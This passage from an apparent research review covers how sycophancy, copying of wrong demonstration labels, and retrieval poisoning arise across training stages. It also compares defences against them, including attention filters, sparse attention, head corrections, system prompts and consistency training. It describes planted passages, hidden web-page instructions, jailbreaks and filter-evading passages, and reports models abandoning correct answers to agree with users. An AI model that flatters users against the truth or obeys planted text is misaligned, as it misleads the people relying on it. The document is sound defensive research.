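The three behaviours may have arisen at different stages of training. Pretraining produces a base model, which developers then usually train on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and afterwards on judgements about which of two replies is better (preference training). Much of the evidence so far would fit an account in which pretraining builds the components that use prompt information, and later training sets how much weight the model gives each source in the prompt. If this account is right, base models should already respond to labels, opinions and passages, and later training should strengthen or weaken those responses without replacing the components behind them.

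### Copying arrives suddenly

*Language Models "Grok" to Copy* tracked how well small models with 162 million parameters copied text during pretraining. Each test prompt contained 50 sequences of random tokens, then repeated the start of one, which the model had to complete. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, levelled off after about 5 billion tokens. Copying was still poor at 10 billion tokens but improved sharply at around 15 billion. Induction heads formed in the shallower layers first and in deeper layers later.

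The timing depended on the number of weight updates, not the amount of text. Models trained on half or twice as much text per update learned to copy after about the same number of updates, roughly 38,000. The test is demanding, and easier kinds of copying probably came much sooner, because a broader measure of how much the models gained from earlier text had stabilised by about 1.85 billion tokens.

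Induction heads may be hard to learn gradually because they use information that previous-token heads add at each position, and neither part is useful without the other. Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, trained small models on sequences of images and labels. The models overcame this obstacle when the sequence included an exact copy of the test image, because identical images are easy to match. Ordinary text contains many exact repetitions, so pretraining on it probably helps in the same way.

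In those sequences the copied image came with its correct label, so a model can learn to repeat the label of an identical example without learning to check it. Label copying could start in the same way, as a habit that pretraining text nearly always rewards.

### Training on similar examples

Later training can change how selectively a model copies. *Contrast Matters* fine-tuned four open models on translation and on turning questions into database queries or other formal representations, with worked examples in the prompt. When the examples were random, the models gradually stopped using them and relied on their weights instead. When the examples were always the ones most similar to the new input, the models never had to learn which examples were relevant, and they became somewhat more prone to blind copying (copying from an example whether or not it was relevant). Training on a mixture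 of prompts avoided both problems: some had only random examples, some had only similar ones, and some had one similar example among random ones.

Blind copying in this sense differs somewhat from label copying. In the test prompts, a paraphrase of the new sentence had the wrong translation attached, and the other translations were shuffled too. The scoring treated repeating the paraphrase's wrong translation as proper use of the prompt, and counted only copying from the unrelated examples as blind. But label copying means repeating the wrong label of a near-identical example. Contrasting examples seem to teach a model which label to copy, and they might leave it just as likely to copy a wrong one, or more likely.

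### How preference training can reward agreement

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. If people prefer replies that agree with them, the language model may learn to agree.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used a dataset of human choices from Anthropic to examine whether people prefer replies that match the user's beliefs. Matching those beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people chose, other things being equal. People also favored truthful replies, so the two preferences conflict when a user is wrong.

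The preference for agreement is fairly weak, and some of it is reasonable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded replies from the same Anthropic collection and two others. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. For correct factual claims, the gap was over 14 points in the first two datasets, so raters who seemed to reward agreement were often rewarding a right answer.

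Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could still learn the broader lesson that agreement is rewarded. The gap also depends on the choice of raters and examples. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what such a reward does to a model. Take a prompt in which the user believes something false, and let $p$ be the probability that the model agrees before preference training. Let $r$ be the reward for a reply and $\beta$ the strength of the training. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the model's agreeing replies and $m_0$ the average over its correcting ones. If the training works ideally, the probability of agreeing changes by

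$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

The change is positive only if $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. When training is weak, this depends on whether agreeing replies receive higher rewards on average. When training is strong, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can outweigh a lower average.

Under the formula, the change also depends on how often the model agreed before preference training. Suppose every agreeing reply earns 1, every correcting reply earns 0, and $\beta$ is 1. A model that agreed 20% of the time would end up agreeing about 40% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time would reach only about 2.7%. A model that never agreed would not change. In this idealised setting, preference training amplifies a tendency that earlier stages produced, as the two-step account requires.

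Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. When they then had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. A model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic overall than the fine-tuned version they compared it with.

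### Is it there before preference training?

Sycophancy is often well established by the time preference training starts. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks at each training stage of three open model families. In all nine comparisons, the score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of the score after preference training, and preference training raised the score in only four. The table shows their results for factual sycophancy, as the percentage of correct answers to mathematical and medical questions that a model gave up under increasingly forceful rebuttals.

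| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

All three models were most sycophantic as base models. But agreement with users' opinions on subjects such as politics and philosophy rose from about 72% in the base models to between 80 and 92% after supervised fine-tuning.

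A 2022 study by Perez and colleagues offers similar evidence. According to the summary in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), it found that large pretrained models already agreed with a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. But a later rerun of one of the study's tests on OpenAI's base models found little or no sycophancy.

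Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, also found very little in most base models. They compared base and tuned versions of five models on seven kinds of misleading prompt, including one in which the user suggests a wrong answer (sycophancy) and one in which the demonstrations have wrong labels (label copying). The percentages below, calculated from their counts, show how often each cue made a model switch from a correct answer to the wrong one it pointed to.

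| Model | Suggested answer: base | Suggested answer: tuned | Wrong demonstrations: base | Wrong demonstrations: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | under 1 | 34 | under 1 | 53 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 14 | under 1 | 25 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 37 | 3 | 64 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 7 | 43 | 7 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25 | 13 | 45 | 12 |

Sycophancy and label copying both rise in four of the five models and both fall in the other. For OLMo-2, Gupta and colleagues also tested the intermediate training stages. Most of the rise came at supervised fine-tuning, when the rate across all cues went from 5.3% to 57.7%. At face value, these results suggest that the two behaviours arise at the same stage, during post-training rather than pretraining.

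The base-model figures may be unreliable, though. The test with suggested answers counted only questions that the model answered correctly without the cue, which left 159 MMLU questions for base Llama and 971 for the tuned version. Yet Yao and colleagues, who ended their prompts with "Answer:", found that post-training changed MMLU accuracy by only a few points. Base Llama was therefore probably not answering the questions properly in Gupta and colleagues' set-up. It may often have been giving the same letter whatever the prompt said, which would look like perfect resistance to the cues. Four of the base models also had identical results on one small dataset, with no changed answers in 81 questions, as expected if each kept giving one letter. The exception was Qwen2.5, the base model that followed the cues most.

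Two behaviours may not share a representation even if their rates rise together during tuning. For each cue, Gupta and colleagues computed the direction separating cases where a tuned model followed the cue from cases where it didn't. The directions for suggested answers and wrong demonstrations had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Qwen2.5 but 0.10 in Llama-3.1-8B, even though tuning appeared to raise the rates of both behaviours in Llama.

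### A claim beside the question and an objection after the answer

Yao and colleagues explain part of the disagreement over base models by separating two quantities that a count of changed answers combines: the model's lead before it reads any claim ($m$ in the earlier sum for planted passages) and the amount by which a claim reduces that lead ($w_k$). They tested 13 versions of models from five families on four sets of multiple-choice questions.

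Claims placed before the question influenced every base model, and the order of influence among sources was already much the same as in the tuned models. Yao and colleagues checked ten comparisons between claims, such as whether a professor had more influence than a stranger who is usually wrong. The direction matched between base and released versions in 196 of 200 cases. Post-training widened the differences in some families, where the effect of claims from the professor and the user rose to between two and four logits above that of a bare mention of the option. It changed the Llama family little.

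Post-training also multiplied the models' leads by about two to twenty. A released model may therefore change its answer less often than its base model while giving the user's claim just as much weight. This could explain why Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that factual sycophancy fell after pretraining, although their rebuttals came in conversation and included arguments.

Merely mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. This repetition bias is some evidence that label copying and factual sycophancy have a common origin in pretraining, but Yao and colleagues did not look for the components responsible.

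When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers. Released models abandoned more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6 and 52% of their most firmly held ones. Models already abandoned answers more often after supervised fine-tuning, and in the Tülu 3 family preference training then reduced this tendency. Yao and colleagues conclude that deferring to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining, while giving in to an objection comes from post-training.

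The second half of that conclusion may not hold generally. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 model versions from 30 training paths and found that models usually began giving in to objections before post-training. They used moral scenarios and wrote the model's first verdict themselves, so the model may have abandoned it more readily than an answer of its own.

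Their study also shows that the boundary between the stages is less clear than their names suggest. In OLMo-3 7B, a user's opposing opinion added 0.24 to the probability of abandoning the verdict at the end of the first stage of pretraining. This effect grew to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of a later stage that introduced instruction-style data. In Apertus 8B, the effect instead rose at supervised fine-tuning, from 0.10 to 0.27. Exposure to text that looks like instructions and replies may matter more than the name of the stage, and a modern base model may already have been trained on a lot of it.

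### The same heads with larger effects

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for the two-step account. They repeated their search for opinion heads in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and found that seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest answer-retrieval heads were the same in both versions. The heads that carry a user's answer forward therefore mostly exist before the model is trained as an assistant.

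On the recovery scale introduced earlier, the ten strongest answer-retrieval heads had an average effect of 0.117 in the base model and 0.118 in the tuned one. The average effect of the ten early heads that were strongest in the tuned model rose from 0.051 to 0.116. Post-training seems to have more than doubled the influence of the stated answer while barely changing the mechanism that outputs an answer.

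Both versions received the bare statement "The answer is (B)" rather than a statement of a user's belief, so the early heads may handle assertions in general, which would fit the common-cause hypothesis. But the tuned model still received its prompt as a user's message, so post-training could have amplified assertions from any source or only those from a user. Putting the same sentence in a retrieved document would help distinguish these possibilities.

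Evidence from earlier in pretraining is patchier. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, 2026) took directions for sycophancy from early versions of two open models, OLMo-3 and Apertus, and added them to post-trained models. In one series of tests, a direction from 420 billion tokens into pretraining made the post-trained model more sycophantic, but directions from 210 and 630 billion tokens had no statistically significant effect.

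### Retrieved text may lose weight

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may erode its ability to learn from context, even though it might be expected to make the model rely more on documents in its prompt. *Contrast Matters* cites *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) and *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) as evidence of this erosion. Its own translation experiments found a similar effect when models were trained on a single task. Those fine-tuned without examples in the prompt became worse than the untuned model at using a closely related example.

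If tuning makes models rely less on documents but give in more to users, a single tendency to go along with the prompt can't explain both changes. The two-step account can, because it gives each source its own weight. But a larger lead for the model's own answer would also make it follow documents less often, even if each document's push stayed the same. Studies of retrieval poisoning have mostly compared finished models, so it is unclear whether post-training reduces the push of a false passage or only increases the lead it has to overcome.

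### How well the two-step account holds up

The account's most specific prediction is that post-training changes the size of existing effects. Chen and colleagues' results for Llama fit this well, and so does the similar ranking of sources in base and tuned models. GPT-J, a pretrained model without instruction tuning, copied wrong labels, which is good evidence that label copying exists before post-training. The evidence that post-training only changes the size of this effect is weaker, because *Contrast Matters* found that further training can change which examples a model copies from as well as how much it copies.

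In Yao and colleagues' study, when a user replied with a wrong answer, released models followed it on 61 to 100% of questions they had answered correctly. If post-training had only given more weight to what users say, a model should still have kept any answer with a large enough lead over the alternatives. Yet the tuned versions of OLMo-2 gave up every one of their most firmly held answers. This looks more like a learned rule to change the answer when a user objects. Qwen2.5 gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers, so post-training doesn't have to produce such a rule.

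Huang and Cai's results for individual questions raise another difficulty, because post-training evidently changes which questions a model gives in on as well as how often it gives in. If post-training only changed how much weight a model gives to users, a tuned model should yield most on largely the same questions as its base model. After allowing for how each model answered without pressure, however, base models predicted little about which questions their tuned versions yielded on. For Tülu 3 8B, the model's own version from the preference stage removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while a model tuned differently from the same base removed only 19%. Two assistants that share a base model, and perhaps the same opinion heads, can therefore fail on different questions.

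## Remedies for each behaviour and whether they carry over

A remedy can change the text a model reads, its internal computation, or its weights. One way to test the common-cause hypothesis is to check whether a remedy for one behaviour also helps with the others. But a remedy could help with all three by making the model use its prompt less, so its side effects matter as much as its benefits.

### Changing what the model reads

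Lyu and colleagues reduced label copying by changing the demonstrations. To build demonstrations for tasks without labelled data, they took sentences from a large text collection and gave them random labels. GPT-J's accuracy on one set of product reviews fell from 73.2% with no demonstrations to 62.1% when they used the sentences most similar to the test input, because the random labels on those sentences misled it.

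Two changes raised this figure to 80.1%. The first was to replace each similar sentence with the one next to it in the collection, which is usually on the same subject but says something different. The second was to label the demonstrations with synonyms of the answer options. The labels were "good" and "bad", while the model had to choose between "great" and "terrible", so it had no exact word to copy.

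In separate tests of each part, the most similar sentences gave the worst results in every model. Sampling at random from the 4,096 most similar sentences worked well, and so did taking the neighbouring sentences. Replacing the labels with unrelated words helped, which suggests that copying the exact word does harm. Synonyms helped more, so the model still benefits from seeing what kind of label to give. The gain from synonyms was largest with the most similar sentences and smallest with the neighbouring ones, as expected if synonyms and neighbouring sentences both reduce the same copying.

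The changes don't always help. On a set of tweets, with the usual scoring method, they lowered GPT-J's accuracy from 32.3% to 20.5%. It scored 39.5% with no demonstrations. A more general drawback is that the changes make the model less sensitive to labels that may be right. The labels in these tests were random, so ignoring them did no harm. If a person has checked the labels, the most similar examples are often the most informative, and replacing them with less similar ones loses that information.

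The simplest remedy for retrieval poisoning is to keep the planted passage from sharing a prompt with the genuine ones. RobustRAG, proposed in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. One version keeps only the keywords that appear in enough of the answers. If nine pages lead to "Canberra" and one leads to "Sydney", "Sydney" appears in only one answer and is discarded.

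Choudhary and colleagues compared this version with their own filter, planting one passage among ten. The figures below are for Mistral-7B on multiple-choice questions about recent news, under the PoisonedRAG attack.

| Defence | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 62.2% | 30.0% |
| Separate answers, shared keywords | 58.0% | 55.0% | 6.0% |
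| Attention filter | 76.0% | 73.8% | 8.4% |

Separating the passages blocked most attacks, but the model answered fewer questions correctly under attack than with no defence. A model that reads each passage alone can't combine facts from several, and may fail to answer from a passage that is only partly relevant. The effect on accuracy varies by model, and Llama-3.1-8B did better on these questions with the keyword method. Averaged over five models, accuracy without an attack was 61.4% with no defence, 56.0% with the keyword method and 59.3% with the filter.

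The filter uses the tendency of a successful planted passage to attract unusually high attention. It adds up the attention that the model's answer pays to each passage, converts the totals to percentages and calculates their variance. While the variance is above a threshold, it removes the passage with the highest score, up to a set limit. Suppose one of ten passages gets 28% of the attention and the other nine get 8% each. The average is 10%, so the variance is

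$$\frac{18^2 + 9 \times 2^2}{10} = 36$$

The threshold in these experiments was 26.2, so the filter removes the first passage. The other nine then have equal shares, and it stops.

The filter needs access to attention weights, which commercial models don't usually provide. For GPT-4o, Choudhary and colleagues computed the attention with Mistral-7B instead, which reduced the attack's success rate on the same test from 25.0% to 6.8%. Planted passages evidently stand out in more than one model. Passages written to evade the filter succeed more often, but optimising one took up to 10,000 seconds per question.

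D-SCAN, Ren and colleagues' detector based on attention collapse, flags poisoned cases but does not correct the answers. It is a linear classifier that uses the entropy, variance and density of a model's attention. Its score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen poisoned case above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance. On three datasets of questions that require several documents, it scored 0.93, 0.83 and 0.91 with ten generated answers per question, and 0.87, 0.80 and 0.88 with one answer, which is closer to ordinary use.

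A much simpler method, using Qwen2.5-7B as a detector without training it for the task, did nearly as well, scoring 0.85, 0.79 and 0.85. Larger Qwen models did worse. The tests contained equal numbers of poisoned and clean cases. If only one question in a thousand involved a planted passage, most of D-SCAN's alarms would probably be false.

Separating the passages and filtering them both rely on honest sources outnumbering planted ones. Choudhary and colleagues assume that most of the fetched passages are honest and that at least two support the right answer. They note that no defence can resolve an even split between true and false evidence without outside knowledge of the truth. When a single user makes a claim, however, the prompt contains no other source to compare it with. The user's message would also stand out in an attention filter whether it was right or wrong, because no other text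 in the prompt would favour an answer.

A system could still ask the model the same question without the claim and compare the two answers. This would show whether the claim changed the answer, but not whether it should have, because the user might be correcting an out-of-date answer. Label copying is closer to retrieval because a prompt often contains several demonstrations that can be compared. If one of five similar reviews has a different label, a filter could remove it. But if every label is wrong, as in the main experiments by Halawi and colleagues, comparing the labels would not expose the errors.

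**System prompts.** When the model has only one claim to consider, a developer can still tell it to be careful with that claim. Shapira and colleagues tested two such instructions. The reflective one told the model to avoid being too agreeable, to consider whether the user's claims were correct, and to point out errors gently. The assertive one told it to treat the user's claims as hypotheses, not to change an answer just because the user pushed back, and to say clearly when the user was wrong. The table compares both instructions with steering and the pruning described earlier. All figures are percentages for Llama-3.1-8B.

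| Measure | No remedy | Reflective prompt | Assertive prompt | Steering | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed: opinions and doubts | 57.4 | 21.8 | 43.2 | 55.0 | 37.5 |
| Answers changed: follow-up pushback | 84.7 | 25.1 | 46.7 | 83.2 | 48.6 |
| Answers changed: user gives an argument | 89.7 | 79.2 | 89.5 | 85.3 | 55.4 |
| Accuracy: TriviaQA | 62.4 | 37.2 | 53.6 | 21.6 | 61.6 |
| Accuracy: MMLU | 57.0 | 35.9 | 54.6 | 45.0 | 57.7 |
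| Accuracy: learning nonsense labels | 90 | 83 | 90 | 67 | 88 |

The reflective prompt has one of the largest side effects, although it looks like the best remedy in the first two rows. It cut the rate of changed answers from 57.4% to 21.8% but also lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 62.4% to 37.2%. That loss is a side effect because the TriviaQA questions contain no user claim to resist.

Llama probably didn't lose the knowledge, because its score on the harder MMLU-Pro questions barely changed (46.4% without the prompt and 47.5% with it). The prompt may have made it hedge or answer in a form that some of the tests scored as wrong. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same prompt only reduced the rate of changed answers from 51.3% to 48.3%, and it caused a similar loss of accuracy, with TriviaQA falling from 39.6% to 22.4%.

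The third row suggests that these prompts may do little against retrieval poisoning, because a planted passage usually gives reasons for the wrong answer. When the user gave a reason, the reflective prompt cut the rate only to 79.2% and the assertive one had almost no effect. Unlike pruning, both prompts also reduced flattery. The reflective one lowered Llama's average score for positive feedback from 49.4 to 25.3, so it seems to make the model less agreeable in general, not just more careful about facts.

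### Changing attention and activations

Steering had the worst trade-off in the table. It hardly reduced sycophancy on the original wording but cut accuracy on TriviaQA by about two-thirds. Shapira and colleagues took the direction from the difference between prompts with a user's wrong suggestion and the same questions without it. They then chose the layer and strength that most favoured the right answer over the suggested one, without considering other tasks. They also added the same vector whether or not the prompt contained an opinion. These choices could explain the poor trade-off.

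Steering can be selective. When Vennemeyer and colleagues steered Qwen3-30B with a direction for false agreement, the side effects on true agreement and praise were small. The results seem to depend heavily on which examples define the direction and whether the search for it penalises damage to other abilities.

Switching off particular attention heads is a more selective approach. It worked fairly well on GPT-J's false induction heads, and Lyu and colleagues tried it on their randomly labelled demonstrations. Zeroing the heads most responsible for copying improved accuracy with every way of choosing the sentences. The gain was largest with the most similar sentences and smallest with the neighbouring ones. It was also smaller when the labels were synonyms. These heads therefore seem to be responsible for much of the copying that the prompt changes prevent.

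This result connects two kinds of remedy for label copying, and switching off opinion heads made Llama-3.1-8B much less sycophantic. But each study measured only the behaviour it set out to reduce, so they don't show whether the remedies for label copying would help with sycophancy, or whether switching off opinion heads would reduce label copying.

**Blocking attention between documents.** *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) describes SDAG, a method that keeps all the passages in one prompt but blocks attention between them. Normally, each token can attend to everything before it, including earlier passages. With SDAG, the tokens of a passage can attend only to earlier tokens in the same passage and to the instructions at the start. The question and answer tokens can still attend to every passage, so the model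 can still combine information from them.

When one of the five passages was planted, SDAG reduced the attack's success rate against an 8-billion-parameter Llama from 41% to 17% on Natural Questions and from 47% to 20% on TriviaQA. Accuracy rose by 4 points on Natural Questions and 15 on TriviaQA, so many of the Natural Questions answers that the attack no longer controlled were still wrong. When two of the five passages were planted, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 52% to 39%, and accuracy fell from 25% to 23%.

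Dekel and colleagues suggest that a planted passage does harm partly by changing how the model represents the honest ones. They saved the internal vectors of honest passages from a normal run and an SDAG run, then had the model answer from one saved passage at a time. The first token of the right answer had an average probability of 0.049 with the normal vectors and 0.060 with the SDAG vectors.

But this can't explain most of the benefit. In the main tests the planted passage came last, so it couldn't have altered the honest passages before it. In a separate comparison, SDAG reduced the attack's success by a similar amount whether the planted passage came last (from 45% to 27%) or first (from 42% to 28%). A planted passage may be less persuasive when it can't attend to the honest passages before it. Or the unfamiliar attention pattern may make the model rely less on any passage, in which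 case the model should also follow honest passages less.

On questions that require at least two documents, with only relevant, honest documents in the prompt, SDAG lowered accuracy from 78% to 71% in Llama, from 78% to 75% in Qwen and from 79% to 73% in Mistral. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples with the new attention pattern raised these figures to 92%, 79% and 80%. But the models with normal attention had no such fine-tuning, so practice on the same kind of question probably explains part of Llama's 92%.

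SDAG has no obvious use against sycophancy, because the user's opinion is usually in the same message as the question. It could in principle stop demonstrations from attending to one another, but the new input would still attend to all of them, so a false induction head could still copy a label.

**Correcting the decision heads.** Sun and colleagues developed a remedy from the circuit they had traced. A decision head chooses an option by comparing the final token with a vector at each option, called its key. They left the original weights alone and added a small correction to how the head computes these keys:

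$$W_K h \;\longrightarrow\; W_K h + B A^\top h$$

Here $h$ is the vector at a token, and $W_K$ is the matrix that normally turns it into a key. $A$ and $B$ have only two columns each, so the correction reads two features of the token and uses them to adjust the key. On factual questions, training rewarded the head for attending to the right option instead of the one the argument supported. On the web-page task, training discouraged choosing the page with a hidden instruction. In both cases, a further penalty discouraged changes to the model's choices when nobody was trying to influence it.

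On new factual questions, the correction raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points across four models. It preserved 95 to 96% of the right answers that the models gave without persuasion. On the web-page task, it reduced the selection of manipulated pages by 29 to 47 points but preserved only 68 to 82% of the models' choices among unmanipulated pages. Corrections to random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. Reversing the sign of the correction made models much easier to persuade, so the correction acts on the mechanism.

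It is less certain how the correction works. Before training it, Sun and colleagues showed that simple probes could distinguish the right option from the persuasion target. But the argument always supported a wrong option, so a probe could succeed just by detecting which option the prompt argued for. The correction might likewise make a model less likely to choose any option the prompt argues for, even a right one. Testing it with sound arguments for right answers that the model had missed would show whether it does.

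This remedy comes closest to applying to both user persuasion and retrieved pages, but it has not been tested on planted facts. A useful test of transfer would be to train the correction only on arguments from users and then apply it to false passages.

### Further training

Training can change how a model uses examples even if no one has identified the attention heads involved. In *Contrast Matters*, training on a mixture of similar and unrelated examples avoided blind copying and kept models accurate. Across 32 combinations of model, language and test set in translation, this mixture was among the best methods whether or not the prompt contained a close match. When a close match was available, models trained only on random examples did worse than models fine-tuned with no examples. Training only on similar examples gave weak results when no close match was available.

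In these tests, models trained on the mixture learned the task only slightly more slowly than those trained on random examples. A bigger concern is that the mixture may increase label copying. The researchers added paraphrases of the target sentence to some training prompts so that models would see very close matches, and they always labelled these paraphrases correctly. This rewards a model for copying the answer from a near-identical example, which leads to errors when that example is mislabelled. A version meant to prevent label copying would need some near-identical examples with wrong answers, along with evidence in the prompt that those answers were wrong.

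To reduce sycophancy, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on prompts in which a user gives an opinion about a claim and the model must judge whether the claim is true. In this data, described in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, the user's opinion was independent of the truth, so a model could not improve its score by agreeing. They also removed claims that the model could not already judge, since training on those might have taught it to guess. After a short period of fine-tuning, models were less likely to follow a user's opinion, including on false sums that they would normally reject.

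If users' opinions in the training data are right no more often than chance, a model that learned perfectly from that data would treat opinions as containing no information and ignore good corrections as well as bad ones. Real users are right more often than chance, especially about their own work or recent events, so training data in which better-supported claims are more often true might be more useful.

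Wei Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) limited the side effects by training only a small part of the model. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, they identified the components that most affected sycophancy, fewer than 5% of the total, then fine-tuned those and froze the rest. This reduced sycophancy at least as well as fine-tuning the whole model and did less damage to general abilities. But freezing most of a model protects only the abilities that depend on the frozen parts. If the selected components also help a model accept corrections from textbooks, training them to resist users could weaken that ability too, and a benchmark of general knowledge would not reveal the loss.

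### Consistency training

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of transfer, in which a model was trained to resist one misleading cue and then tested on others. Chain-of-thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. When a user suggests a wrong answer, this reasoning may support it without mentioning the suggestion. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) has three steps.

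1. Ask the model a question with no misleading cue and save its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a cue to the same question, such as a user's suggestion that the answer is B.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce the saved response when it sees the question with the cue.

The method uses the model's own response as the target, so it needs no answer key. It teaches the model to answer as though the cue were absent, even if its original answer was wrong.

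Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, now an old model, to ignore suggested answers, then tested it with nine kinds of cue on seven question-answering tasks. The cues included demonstrations with wrong labels, which correspond to label copying, and distracting text in the prompt, which is closer to a planted passage. On tasks not used in training, the training reduced the effect of suggested answers by 86%. It reduced the effect of the other kinds of cue by 37% on average.

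If each cue originally made a model give the wrong answer on an extra 40% of questions, then after training a suggested answer would do so on about 6% and the average other cue on about 25%. Resistance to users' suggestions therefore carried over to other cues, but less than half as strongly.

The strong form of the common-cause hypothesis predicts some transfer of this kind, while the hypothesis that the mechanisms are entirely separate predicts little or none. But the 37% average combines cues as different as wrong labels and a challenge to the model's first answer, so it doesn't measure transfer to label copying alone. A large effect on other forms of user pressure could raise the average even if the effect on labels were small.

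Training against one behaviour could also reduce the others even if they don't share a mechanism. The training might teach the model a general policy of solving the question first and disregarding hints, and the model could apply that policy to cues it processes through different heads. Training might also make the model more confident in its own answers. In the earlier sum for planted passages, this would increase the lead $m$ without reducing the weight $w_k$ of any cue, and all three behaviours would become rarer. Comparing the model's log-odds with and without each cue, before and after training, would help distinguish a larger lead from a weaker response to the cue.

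*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to jailbreaks, which are prompts that surround a harmful request with text designed to make a model comply. The study applied BCT to Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared it with activation consistency training (ACT), which trains the model's internal vectors on the altered prompt to match those on the plain one. The two methods reduced sycophancy equally well, but BCT worked better against jailbreaks.

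The two problems don't necessarily share a cause just because one recipe works on both, since the recipe can teach a model to ignore almost any addition to a prompt. ACT could still help test the common-cause hypothesis because it acts directly on internal vectors. Researchers could train a model with ACT on users' opinions alone, then check whether wrong labels and false passages also changed its residual stream less than before.

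Both methods share the weakness of Wei, Huang and colleagues' data. They treat the added text as irrelevant, but a user's claim is sometimes evidence. Suppose a model wrongly answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, and a user then provides an encyclopedia entry with the correct answer, "Canberra". Training the model to match its original response would teach it to repeat "Sydney". Consistency training therefore needs a rule for which additions should leave the answer unchanged, and choosing that rule is much of the difficulty.

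### Scoring resistance and correction together

A test that contains only false claims can't distinguish a model that rejects false claims from one that rejects all claims. Suppose a test has 200 invented questions. On 100, the model starts with the right answer and a user asserts a wrong one without support. On the other 100, the model starts with a wrong answer and a reliable reference gives the right one. The table compares the original model with the same model under each of two remedies.

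| Model | False claims adopted | Corrections accepted | Right answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 80 | 40 + 80 = 120 |
| Remedy A | 20 | 30 | 80 + 30 = 110 |
| Remedy B | 30 | 75 | 70 + 75 = 145 |

Remedy A scores best on the usual measure of sycophancy, cutting the rate from 60% to 20%, but it leaves the model with fewer right answers than before because it blocks more good corrections than false claims. With remedy B, the model is slightly more sycophantic than with remedy A but much more useful. Remedy A gives only slightly more right answers than the 100 a model would get if it ignored every correction and claim.

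The comparison also depends on how common false claims are. If $f$ is the share of claims that are false, $h$ the rate at which a model adopts them and $u$ the rate at which it accepts corrections, then its accuracy is

$$f(1-h) + (1-f)\,u$$

Remedy A beats the original model only when $0.8f + 0.3(1-f) > 0.4f + 0.8(1-f)$, where $f$ is the fraction of claims that are false. This requires $f$ to be above 5/9, or about 56%, so remedy A might suit a system under constant attack but not a tutor whose students mostly quote their textbooks accurately. Remedy B beats the original when $f$ is above about 14%, and it beats remedy A when $f$ is below about 82%.

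Real remedies often resemble remedy A. The system prompts and steering that Shapira and colleagues tested made models less likely to accept claims from both users and credible sources, including useful corrections.

The pruning results also look different when corrections are considered alongside false claims. Before pruning, a reliable source's correction influenced Llama's log-odds slightly more than a user's bare false claim did, but after pruning it had less influence than the false claim. In Qwen, the correction's advantage grew slightly. The comparison is approximate because the two kinds of claim appeared on different questions, but pruning seems to have made Llama worse at favouring reliable corrections over bare false claims, and Qwen slightly better.

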